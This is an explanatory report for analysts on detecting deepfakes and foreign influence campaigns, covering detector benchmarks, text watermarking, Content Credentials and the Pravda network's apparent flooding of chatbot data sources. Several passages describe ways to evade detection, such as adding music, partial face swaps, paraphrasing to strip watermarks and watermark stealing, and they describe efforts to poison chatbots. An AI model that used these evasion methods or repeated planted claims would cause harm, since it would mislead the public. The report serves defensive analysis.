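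Many traces of AI generation lie in fine detail, which compression discards to make files smaller. A clip sent through several messaging apps may have been compressed each time. Forgers can also blur or shrink a file on purpose. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark from the identity-checking company Sumsub in which simple changes to quality defeated most of the open-source detectors.

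### Laboratory scores and real fakes

Most of the high scores published for detectors come from tests on datasets that researchers made themselves. Celeb-DF, described in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), contains 590 real celebrity videos and 5,639 deepfakes. A detector can do well on it by recognising one kind of face swap.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on items that users of social media and of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service popular with journalists, had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites. The table gives AUC scores, where guessing would score 0.5. The first two columns are averages for three open-source detectors for each type of media.

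| | Open-source, laboratory sets | Open-source, 2024 material | Best open-source after further training | Best commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The open-source detectors were barely better than guessing on real-world fakes. One flagged 99.9% of the synthetic images, but only because it flagged nearly every image.

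After training on 60% of the new material, the same detectors did much better on the remaining video and audio. Outdated training data therefore seems to have caused much of the failure. An agency can fix that, but it has to keep collecting new fakes for as long as it uses the detector.

The best commercial detectors correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio recordings and 82% of images. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the hardest recordings. They estimate that trained people would get at least 90% right, since their labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of the items they checked twice. That estimate could also be too high, because two labellers can agree on a wrong answer.

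Chandra and colleagues also looked at which items caused the errors:

| Feature of the item | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Video apparently made by a newer type of generator | 21% lower, or 5% after further training |
| Video with some real faces and some altered ones | 31% lower, or 17% after further training |
| Audio with background music | 18% lower, even after further training |
| Audio in a language other than English | 7% lower, even after further training |
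| Image with text written over it | 9% lower, even after further training |

Adding music takes a forger a few seconds, and it mostly made the detectors miss fakes. Partly altered videos are hard to detect because most detectors assume a video is either entirely real or entirely fake. A forger who changes one face in a real video of a group meeting is more likely to escape detection than one who invents the whole scene.

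The commercial products dated from December 2024, and both the products and the generators have changed since. In 2026, detectors still performed worse on real-world material than on laboratory material. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* reports that the best detectors' accuracy falls towards chance on images from online communities that were chosen because they fool people. An agency should therefore test any product on a few hundred recent items of its own before buying it.

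Chatbots are unreliable at identifying AI-made media. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the item themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

AI-written text is even harder to detect than AI-made pictures or recordings. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew its detector of AI-written text because it was too inaccurate. By the company's figures, it had caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. A detector has little to measure in a short post, which contains perhaps 50 words, compared with a million pixels in an ordinary picture. A forger can also have another model rewrite the text to evade detection. For short posts, the behaviour of the accounts that spread them is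 usually better evidence than the wording.

### Watermarks

A watermark makes detection much easier, because the checker knows exactly what to look for. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method for text that favours a secret set of words:

1. Before the model writes each token, its software uses a secret key and the preceding token to pick a random part of the vocabulary, called the green list.
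2. The software slightly raises the score of every green token. Where several words would fit, the model now tends to choose a green one.
3. Later, a checker with the same key works out the green list for each position and counts how many tokens are on it.

The checker then calculates

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *g* is how many of them are green, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Text without the watermark should have about *γT* green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count, so *z* is how many standard deviations *g* is above the count expected by chance.

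Suppose each green list holds half the vocabulary, and 130 of a text's 200 tokens are green. Unmarked text would have about 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1, so *z* is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Detectors commonly report a watermark when *z* is above 4, which happens for about three in 100,000 unmarked texts.

The method needs a fair amount of text. A post of 40 tokens with the same 65% share of green ones has a *z* of only 1.9. At that share, a checker needs about 180 tokens to reach 4. The method also needs text in which the model had real choices. If a user asks for the opening of a famous speech, each next word has only one correct choice, whether it is green or not.

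Rewriting weakens the mark quickly. Each green list depends on the preceding token, so replacing a word also spoils the check on the next one. If someone replaces half the words at random, only about a quarter of the original pairs of adjacent words survive. The green share in the example then falls to about 54%, and the checker needs about 2,800 tokens to detect the mark.

Picture and sound generators can hide similar watermarks across many pixels or moments, usually in a form meant to survive compression. A watermark only helps if the forger's generator adds one. Anyone who runs a text model with public weights can leave it out, because they control the software that chooses the model's words. To check for a watermark, an agency also needs the key or a checking service from whoever holds it.

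Attackers can also remove or forge some watermarks. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes "watermark stealing", in which an attacker does this by working out the hidden pattern from a model's output. An attacker could add a forged mark to a genuine leaked document to make it look AI-written. A watermark is therefore good evidence that a text came from a particular generator, unless someone had both the skill and a reason to fake it.

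### Signed records and Content Credentials

Content Credentials are signed records embedded in a picture, video or audio file. A camera can add one when it takes a photograph, and software can add one when it exports a file. The record can list the device or program used, the time, the edits and whether AI was involved, along with a digest of the content. The software then signs the record, just as a publisher signs a model's manifest.

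If somebody crops the photograph in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a signed entry that describes the crop and refers to the earlier record. If somebody changes the photograph without updating the record, the digest no longer matches, so the reader can see that the file has changed since the last signature, but not what changed.

The record is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many websites remove it when they process an upload. A file without a record may be a forgery or an ordinary photograph that somebody sent through a messaging app. Most genuine files still have no record, so a missing record is almost no evidence that a file is forged.

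NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), joint guidance with the Australian, Canadian and British cyber security agencies, recommends "durable" credentials to deal with this problem. These add a watermark to the content and store its fingerprint in a database. Unlike a cryptographic digest, the fingerprint changes little when somebody resizes or compresses the picture. A checker can use the watermark or the fingerprint to find the original record, then compare the original picture with the copy, since two similar pictures can have similar fingerprints.

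As with a signed model file, a valid signature doesn't prove that the content is genuine. Someone could display a fake on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera to get a valid record. A forger can also replace a file's record with a false one signed with another key, so the reader has to check whether the signer is trustworthy. *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), from C2PA, the coalition that maintains the standard, covers what the credentials can do and a conformance programme.

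The most immediate use of provenance records for agencies is probably on their own output. A joint report on provenance from Britain's and Canada's cyber security centres calls on organisations to do more to show the public where their information comes from, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Agencies Push for Digital Trust Amid AI Era*. A defence ministry that signs its official videos gives journalists a quick way to confirm that one is real. Once it signs all of them consistently, journalists also have reason to suspect an "official" video that lacks a record.

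### Screening a feed

A detector must be much more accurate to screen a whole feed than to help assess a single suspicious item. If 20,000 of a million posts (2%) are synthetic, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 2% false alarm rate correctly flags 19,000 of them, but also flags 19,600 of the 980,000 genuine posts. About 49% of its alarms are therefore right.

The best commercial detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested would perform as follows on the same feed. The false alarm rates are calculated from the accuracy, precision and detection rates that the researchers published.

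| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 2% | 19,000 | 19,600 | 49% |
| Best commercial, images | 71% | about 1% | 14,200 | about 10,000 | just under 60% |
| Best commercial, video | 77% | about 21% | 15,400 | about 200,000 | about 7% |

The last two rows probably overstate false alarms, because somebody had already found the genuine items in that collection suspicious. An ordinary feed contains many family photographs and football clips that nobody would doubt. But even if the video detector's false alarm rate were a quarter as high, about three in four of its alarms would be wrong.

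At one minute per alarm, reviewing the 38,600 alarms in the first row would take about 640 hours, or a day's work for 80 people. As with altered pictures, it makes more sense to check only the items that matter most. Among the 1,000 most shared posts, the same detector would raise about 39 alarms if 2% of those posts were synthetic too.

A text watermark check with a threshold of 4 would raise only about 30 false alarms in 980,000 genuine posts. It would miss every synthetic post whose generator added no watermark, and most short synthetic posts. Because false alarms are so rare, an agency can check every post for watermarks and save the forensic detectors for posts that matter.

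### One urgent clip

Suppose a 40-second video appears at two o'clock showing a general announcing that border troops will withdraw at midnight, and a commander wants an assessment by three. The analyst saves the best available copy, with its web address and digest, before anyone can delete it, and checks it for a signed record or watermark. The analyst then looks for the source, because finding the original can settle the question, which no detector can do.

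To check a clip of a general speaking, an analyst searches the web for single frames and for the general's exact words. An older copy may show that the clip comes from a speech given two years earlier. A broadcaster's full-length recording may show that someone replaced ten seconds of sound. Meanwhile, a colleague can call the general's office on a number the agency already has, and check whether the general was in the city where the clip was supposedly filmed, whether the uniform and the weather fit, and whether anyone else filmed the event.

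The forensic checks come next. Chandra and colleagues, whose labellers worked in much the same order, relied mainly on whether the mouth moved in time with the voice. They also looked for impossible anatomy and scenes that made no social sense. If they had only audio, they called it fake only when they could hear something wrong and at least two commercial detectors also flagged it, because a skilled human impersonator can sound as convincing as a machine. They labelled an item "unknown" if the evidence was insufficient.

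A detector's result should change an analyst's estimate, but often by less than the analyst expects. If the analyst initially thinks a clip is 50% likely to be synthetic, a flag from the best commercial video detector in the table raises that probability to 0.77 / (0.77 + 0.21), or about 79%, and a pass lowers it to about 23%. The image detector is more useful for confirming a fake, since a flag would raise 50% to about 98%, but a pass would still leave about 23% because it misses many fakes. A second detector adds little if it was trained on similar data.

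The analyst's report should keep three judgements apart: whether AI made or altered the clip, whether what it shows happened, and who is responsible. Each can have a different answer. The American intelligence agencies' writing standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, gives fixed meanings to words of probability, so that "likely" means 55–80%. It also separates probability from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. The analyst in this case might write:

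> The voice in the clip is very likely synthetic. The lip movements do not match the sound in three places, and two detectors flagged the file. Our confidence is moderate because we worked from a compressed copy and have not found the original. The general's office denies the announcement, and we have seen no sign of a withdrawal. We do not know who made the clip. A full recording of the event would change this assessment.

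The commander can act on this at once, for example by keeping troops in place while a patrol checks the border. Telling the commander only that software rated the clip "87% fake" would be much less useful, because a detector's score is often not a probability, and even when it is, it depends on how common fakes were in the test data.

### Synthetic does not mean false

Even a perfect detector of AI-made material would not identify disinformation. A real video of an old explosion with a false date is disinformation, but the detector would correctly pass it as real. It would also flag much synthetic material that makes no false claim. If one synthetic post in a hundred were part of a hostile deception, about 190 of the 38,600 alarms from the million-post feed would be for such posts.

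Groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Some campaigns used AI instead of stock footage, for example to show a handshake, while others used it to invent statements. An ad by Ken Paxton, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, shows his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender that he never gave (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Even a perfect detector of AI-made material would flag both kinds of ad without showing which ones contain invented statements.

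Labels didn't reliably identify AI-generated political ads either. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that only 27% of 220 such ads carried a disclaimer about AI. The count came from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks campaign advertising. Five weeks earlier, the project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had reported disclaimers on 31% of 164 ads, so only about nine of the 56 ads added in between can have had one.

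The true share with a disclaimer was probably lower still. The project found its ads partly by searching for disclaimers, and otherwise through news reports and staff who spotted them, so it was most likely to miss unlabelled ads with convincing footage. Its figures also can't show how many advertisers broke the law, because only 30 states required a disclaimer, and Texas bans political deepfakes only in the last 30 days before an election, as PolitiFact notes. Enforcement is also slow. OPB (2026) reported that in July, Oregon was still investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, a congressional candidate, had broken its disclosure law with videos he posted before losing his primary in May.

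The presence or absence of a label is therefore poor evidence of whether an ad is genuine or deceptive. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a parody of President Trump as a baby that carried YouTube's label for synthetic content, while an attack video from Senator John Cornyn that showed a rival as a show dog had no label. Hardly anyone would take either for a real event. Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan project's directors, told Rogelberg that even voters who know an ad is AI-made may absorb its false claims.

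An intelligence agency should not judge most of these ads, because they are domestic political speech. But its analysts find the same mixture in the foreign media they monitor. They should use a detector to find out whether an item was made with AI, and check its claims separately.

### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, anyone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of the crowd at Kamala Harris's rally near Detroit was AI-made. Reporters could quickly disprove the claim because other photographers had taken pictures of the same crowd and broadcasters had filmed it live. They would have no such footage or pictures to compare with a secret recording of two people in a room.

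*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts were worried about this effect before the midterms, as well as about the fakes themselves. Ridout described voters who conclude that they can't tell what is true and so believe nothing. It is unclear how common this reaction is, and denials may not always succeed.

Imperfect detectors make it easier to falsely claim that a genuine video is fake. Suppose someone runs a genuine video through five detectors, each of which wrongly flags 20% of real videos. If the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one flags the video is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The person can then publish that result and omit the rest. An agency that reports a detector's finding should therefore list every detector it ran, including those that disagreed.

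A false alarm can also do more harm than a missed fake. If an analyst labels a genuine recording of a massacre as synthetic, the perpetrators can quote the agency in their defence. Before declaring such a recording fake, the agency should require positive evidence of forgery, such as the original that the forger altered. Without such evidence, it should say that it could not authenticate the recording.

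Preparation helps most with an agency's own material. The agency can keep the original files from its cameras and drones, sign them digitally when they are made, and log everyone who handles them. If an opponent later calls the footage fake, the agency can let independent experts examine the original. When footage comes from a witness's phone, the best defence is to quickly get the original file and any recordings of the same event from other angles.

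## Detecting influence campaigns, including those aimed at chatbots

Analysts who look for influence campaigns pay more attention to how a message spreads than to whether it is true. A campaign can consist entirely of opinions and accurate facts, and people share false stories every day without anyone organising them. The distinguishing sign of a campaign is secret coordination between accounts or websites that look independent. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), defines foreign information manipulation as behaviour that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and says that most of it is legal.

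### Signs of coordination

Every sign of coordination has innocent explanations too, and AI has weakened some signs more than others.

| Evidence | Innocent explanation | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Many accounts use the same wording | People copy a slogan or petition | A model can word every post differently |
| Accounts share the same links within seconds | Breaking news, or a scheduling tool | Little, since operators could already vary the timing |
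| Accounts have similar profiles and creation dates | Many new users join a platform at once | A model can invent a different face and life story for each account, but it cannot backdate the account |
| Websites share servers, registration details or advertising codes | Cheap hosts put thousands of sites on one server | Almost nothing |
| One organisation pays for all of it | Open advertising or a public grant | Almost nothing |

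Unrelated accounts can also match. Supporters of the same party read the same articles, so an analyst should compare a suspicious pair with other supporters of that party. Comparing them with accounts that choose links at random would be misleading, since two accounts that each pick 20 of the day's 1,000 most popular links at random will share only 0.4 links on average, and an overlap of 15 would look damning. Larger searches also produce more chance matches. A set of 10,000 accounts contains about 50 million pairs, so if one unrelated pair in a million matches by chance, the search will find 50 false matches. Analysts therefore want several kinds of evidence before they call a group of accounts a network.

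Repeated text is still a clue. According to the EEAS, AI-written propaganda often follows near-identical templates in every language. Attempts to hide the use of AI can also leave traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a pro-Russian operation in Africa that told ChatGPT to avoid long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI. In one article on a Ghanaian website, somebody had removed the dashes afterwards, garbling the text.

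### From the first signal to attribution

An investigation usually starts with one suspicious item. In June 2024, before France's snap election, a website offered voters a €100 "Macron bonus" for supporting the president's coalition. Its address, ensemble-24.fr, was similar to the coalition's real one, ensemble-2024.fr.

The analyst first saves the item and records whatever is public about it, such as a site's registration date or who manages a page. *Network analysis and attribution*, a guide for journalists, describes a Facebook page about fake news in Mali. The page was presented as belonging to a student group there, but its managers were in Portugal and Senegal.

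Next, the analyst looks for other sites or accounts with the same unusual features. VIGINUM, the French service that monitors foreign digital interference, found that the fake coalition site used two internet addresses also linked to berliner-wochenzeitung.de. Neighbouring addresses hosted other sites in CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites. VIGINUM concluded with high confidence that CopyCop's operators had registered the coalition site, and Microsoft and the security company Recorded Future reached the same view. A shared server alone would have been much weaker evidence.

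The analyst then maps how stories spread. CopyCop works with a larger Russian campaign that Microsoft named Storm-1516. VIGINUM's 2025 report analyses 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025. Throwaway or paid accounts post a story first, foreign news sites repeat it, and a network of pro-Russian accounts then amplifies it. In the first operation, a fake journalist claimed that President Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a property in Egypt for $5 million. Four months later, the journalist's supposed brother accused Ukrainian intelligence of murdering him. Egyptian newspapers, which the operators had probably paid, printed the accusation, and Egypt's interior ministry had to deny it. AI can write such a story in seconds, but the operators still need accounts and news sites to spread it, and they often reuse the same ones.

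Analysts group operations that seem to have the same operator into an "information manipulation set", even if they don't know who the operator is. EU DisinfoLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026) points out that without a shared list of these sets, several organisations may report one campaign under different names, which makes the threat look bigger than it is. Merging sets on too little evidence is also a mistake. OpenAI found that an account in one Chinese campaign had posted the same images as accounts in another, but judged that this was not enough to link the two campaigns conclusively.

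Attributing a campaign to a government requires evidence about people and money. For Storm-1516, VIGINUM confirmed the involvement of John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia, and of people from the circles of the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and the ideologue Alexander Dugin. Its evidence of direct state control is weaker and rests largely on a man publicly accused of financing and coordinating the operation, whom VIGINUM calls only a "potential" officer of Russian military intelligence. Blaming a country in public is a separate, political decision. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) came out on the same day as VIGINUM's report.

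Most investigations never get as far as attributing a campaign to a state. The EEAS recorded 540 incidents in 2025 and attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China. It says the other 65% showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. It classed 86% of the roughly 3,000 most active channels it mapped only as "state-aligned". Some people post messages that suit Moscow because they agree with them, and a checklist from EU DisinfoLab (2026) warns analysts not to treat endorsement as attribution.

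### Campaigns that used AI

The EEAS found AI in 147 incidents in 2025, or 27% of the total, up from 41 the year before. It also found that much of the material was poor and that few real users engaged with it. Its figures depend on which platforms' data it can access. About 88% of the posts and other items it recorded were on X, partly because X gives researchers easier access than most large platforms do.

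Storm-1516 now uses AI heavily. Microsoft counted more than 1,000 AI-generated videos made for it in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45 of its campaigns against Armenia, using traces in the websites as well as social media posts. The EEAS says ordinary viewers can easily tell that the operation's AI videos are fake, and that engagement has been limited.

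OpenAI found a second Russian campaign among its own users and banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian outlet whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The main user wrote prompts in Russian and received batches of comments in English. OpenAI searched for the exact wording and found it on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection with Rybar. One prompt had produced seven tweets, and six of them appeared on six different X accounts. The most viewed had over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least viewed had 57, on an account with 827. The same model had written all the tweets at once, so the size of the audience seems to have depended on who posted them. The user also worked on plans for interfering in African politics, the most ambitious with a budget of up to $600,000 a year, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone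 had carried them out.

In the third case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. Investigators found an unusual hashtag from the report on X, YouTube and other sites. None of the YouTube videos had more than four views, and the most viewed image on the art site Pixiv had 108.

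The user's other reports described a much larger effort, with 300 operators in one province alone. One report counted over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts had received over 300 shares or comments. Harassment may have worked better than persuasion. The user claimed that operators had filed thousands of complaints against the dissident Hui Bo to get his X account restricted. OpenAI found that the account was restricted but couldn't confirm why.

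### What AI companies can see

An agency that found the anti-Takaichi posts would have seen only the posts, while OpenAI also saw the plan, the refused request and the operator's assessment of the results. OpenAI can also see what language the prompts are written in. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network that campaigned against American data centres, writing its prompts in Chinese and asking for posts in English.

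OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users who prompted in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian. They promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank in Israel with an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from its website, 34 were copies of other people's work. One text called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light, so it was probably a machine translation. The institute's accounts had few followers, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 each.

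AI companies, too, see only part of a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that operators increasingly divide their work among several companies' models. The Chinese user reported that teams had tried models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, where no AI company can see the prompts. OpenAI couldn't tell how Rybar's text reached the unconnected accounts, but the platforms might be able to find out from login records. An intelligence agency may be able to find out who gave the orders by tracing payments or intercepting messages. Company reports cover only the campaigns that a company caught and chose to publish, so they can't show how common such campaigns are.

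### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that seems to have been built for machines to read. The sites carry no original content and republish material in bulk from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official sites. In February 2024 VIGINUM reported on the network, which it called Portal Kombat, and traced it to TigerWeb, a company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025.

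The research firm CheckFirst tracks the Pravda network. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) reports 15,046,455 articles from June 2023 to late October 2026, on 88 websites in 47 languages. CheckFirst's previous total was about 7 million, but much of the increase comes from older articles it had missed. The network published about 18,600 articles a day in 2025 and about 17,300 a day in 2026, so sanctions did not stop it, but its output is not growing. Other researchers put the number of sites at 150 or at more than 190, probably because they count subdomains differently and looked at different times.

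Few people read the sites directly; The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded in February 2025 that the network aimed to influence chatbots rather than individual readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers call this "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

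There is little direct evidence of that aim. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes Dougan telling Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". But VIGINUM ties Dougan to CopyCop and Storm-1516, which are separate operations. Publishing in bulk doesn't prove the aim either, since a contractor paid per article would do the same whether or not machines read the articles.

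Whatever the intention, the articles reach places where AI developers collect text. Nelly P. reports that DFRLab found about 40,000 of the English articles in Common Crawl, and that CheckFirst found over 1,900 links to the network in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Developers can remove the network's own sites from their training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes for a multilingual European model. Removing claims that have spread to other sites is much harder.

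### How often chatbots repeat the claims

In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported on a test of ten leading chatbots using 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no clear verdict in 18%.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different result a month later. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running four separate sessions of each chatbot in both Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the link to support the false claim.

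The choice of questions explains part of the gap. NewsGuard asked only about stories the network had pushed. Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard, wrote five about obscure details found only in Pravda articles, and added three about well-known claims that the press had already debunked. All 34 links appeared in answers to the ten narrow questions in the first two groups, in about 11% of those answers.

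The two teams also counted differently. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation, used prompts designed to get past safety filters, and did not publish its full list of questions. Their own 416 answers came from repeating the same 13 questions, all in English, so their study is smaller than that number suggests. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 bad answers, so a different choice of chatbots could easily have changed the headline figure.

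The study's explanation is "data voids", subjects that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject may find only the Pravda version. This explanation fits the results well, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, because someone who invents an event creates a subject that no reliable source covers and can fill the gap in advance. The study casts more doubt on the idea that the network has changed what chatbots say about well-reported events.

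Newer tests have found similar results. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that rates news sites, deliberately asked chatbots about claims with little or no mainstream coverage. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their 128 answers, including answers that named the Russian source and added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

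The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a Russian foundation under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, and another 31% used them without naming their source.

| Test | Subject of the questions | Chatbots | Share of answers repeating or supporting the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False stories spread by the network | 10 | 33% |
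| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | A mixture of obscure and well-known claims | 4 | 5% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned foundation | 5 | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 2 | About 70%, or 20–34% stated as true |

Each test used different questions and definitions, so these figures can't show whether chatbots are getting better or worse. None of the tests measured how often real users ask such questions.

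### Monitoring chatbots with standard questions

An agency can get a usable trend by asking the same questions in the same way every month:

1. Choose about 40 false claims, some obscure and some widely debunked, and write a neutral question about each. Add a few invented claims that nobody has published. If a chatbot agrees with those as well, it may simply be accepting whatever the question implies.
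2. Have native speakers write the questions in each language that matters. Kimi K2's answers in Chinese were far more slanted than its answers in English, so an English test is not enough.
3. Ask each question several times in new sessions, through the same app or website that the public uses.
4. Save the whole answer, its links, the date and the model's name.
5. Have two people independently mark whether each answer states the claim as fact, attributes it to a source, rejects it or doesn't mention it.

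Testers need to ask a chatbot the same question several times because its answers vary. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, the answers ranged from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence. If a chatbot gives a false answer 20% of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once rises from 20% when asking once to 83% when asking eight times.

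As in acceptance tests, though, repeating a question adds less precision than asking a new one. With 40 questions asked eight times each, a measured rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points if all 320 answers were independent. If the chatbot nearly always answers a given question the same way, the margin is about 12 points. Testing three chatbots in four languages this way would produce 3,840 answers, and one person would need about 128 hours to read them at two minutes each.

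When a chatbot repeats a false claim, the agency can ask the same question again with web search switched off, if the service allows it. If the claim disappears, it probably came from a search result. GDI found that Claude sometimes used web pages without citing them, so counting links can miss sources. Blocking known sites may not help much. In GDI's small trial, excluding 191 sites removed nearly all of them from Claude's searches, but the number of answers that agreed with the claims hardly changed.

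This kind of monitoring has a political advantage because the agency reads only the answers to its own questions and doesn't collect anything citizens have written.

### Effects on belief

Views and shares measure how far a message travelled, but they are weak evidence of whether it changed anyone's mind. OpenAI rates campaigns on a six-point "breakout scale", which also measures only spread. OpenAI put the Rybar operation at the top of the third level because its posts reached several communities on several platforms but no mainstream news outlet.

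One of the few studies of a real campaign examined Russian accounts on Twitter during the 2016 American election. Eady and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) surveyed about 1,500 Americans and analyzed which Twitter accounts they followed. Exposure to the Russian accounts was heavily concentrated among a small group of strongly Republican users, and the researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study could have missed small effects, and it did not cover other platforms.

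Experiments show that propaganda can persuade people who read it. In a 2024 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Goldstein and colleagues found that about 24% of Americans agreed with a propaganda claim without reading an article about it. Agreement rose to about 44% among those who read an article written by GPT-3, an early language model, and 47% among those who read the original propaganda. But the researchers gave people the article and questioned them immediately afterwards, while most of the Chinese posts against Takaichi apparently reached nobody.

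Even less is known about chatbots. Users may trust a chatbot more than an anonymous account, and its false answers reach people who have asked a question. Alyukov and colleagues point out that most research relies on artificial experiments, and suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on what people ask. Without such data, nobody can estimate how many people have received a Pravda claim from a chatbot, let alone how many believed it.

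### The dispute over government monitoring

The United States closed most of its federal offices for detecting influence campaigns within a year. Congress let the legal authority of the State Department's Global Engagement Center expire in December 2024, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the smaller office that succeeded it in April 2025. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its core functions to other parts of government.

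Critics of these offices feared that governments would use foreign threats as a reason to police lawful speech at home. Their best-known example is a grant of about $100,000 from the Global Engagement Center to the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). GDI later published a list of the ten "riskiest" American news sites, most of them conservative or libertarian. The State Department said the grant was for work abroad. Critics replied that public money had still strengthened an organisation that steered advertisers away from American publishers. In December 2025 the department barred GDI's chief executive from entering the United States.

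Defenders of the offices say nobody else can combine secret intelligence with public evidence, so some foreign operations will now go unseen. The administration named no single successor. The FBI still has its general counter-intelligence powers, but public reporting now depends more on companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, on researchers and on European governments. Companies can stop publishing at any time, and they can't see intercepted messages or most payments.

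A foreign government has no right to pose as a thousand American voters, but an analyst who looks for the fake accounts will also read posts by real Americans who agree with them. The 65% of EEAS incidents without an attribution show how often fake and real accounts are hard to tell apart.

France has tried to define foreign digital interference in law. VIGINUM, part of the Prime Minister's secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN), studies public content and may treat a case as foreign digital interference only if four conditions hold: a foreign actor is involved; the content is clearly false or misleading; its spread is artificial or automated, massive and deliberate; and it threatens the nation's fundamental interests. VIGINUM can't order anyone to remove a post, and an ethics and scientific committee oversees its work.

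*Ingérences étrangères* (Paquette, 2026) reports that the French government decided in June 2026 to give VIGINUM more resources before the 2027 presidential election. In October the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, said that about a hundred foreign digital operations had targeted the election since the summer. Senators were then debating a bill against foreign interference and thought it too weak, according to *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d’opérations » numériques d’ingérences étrangères* (David, 2026).

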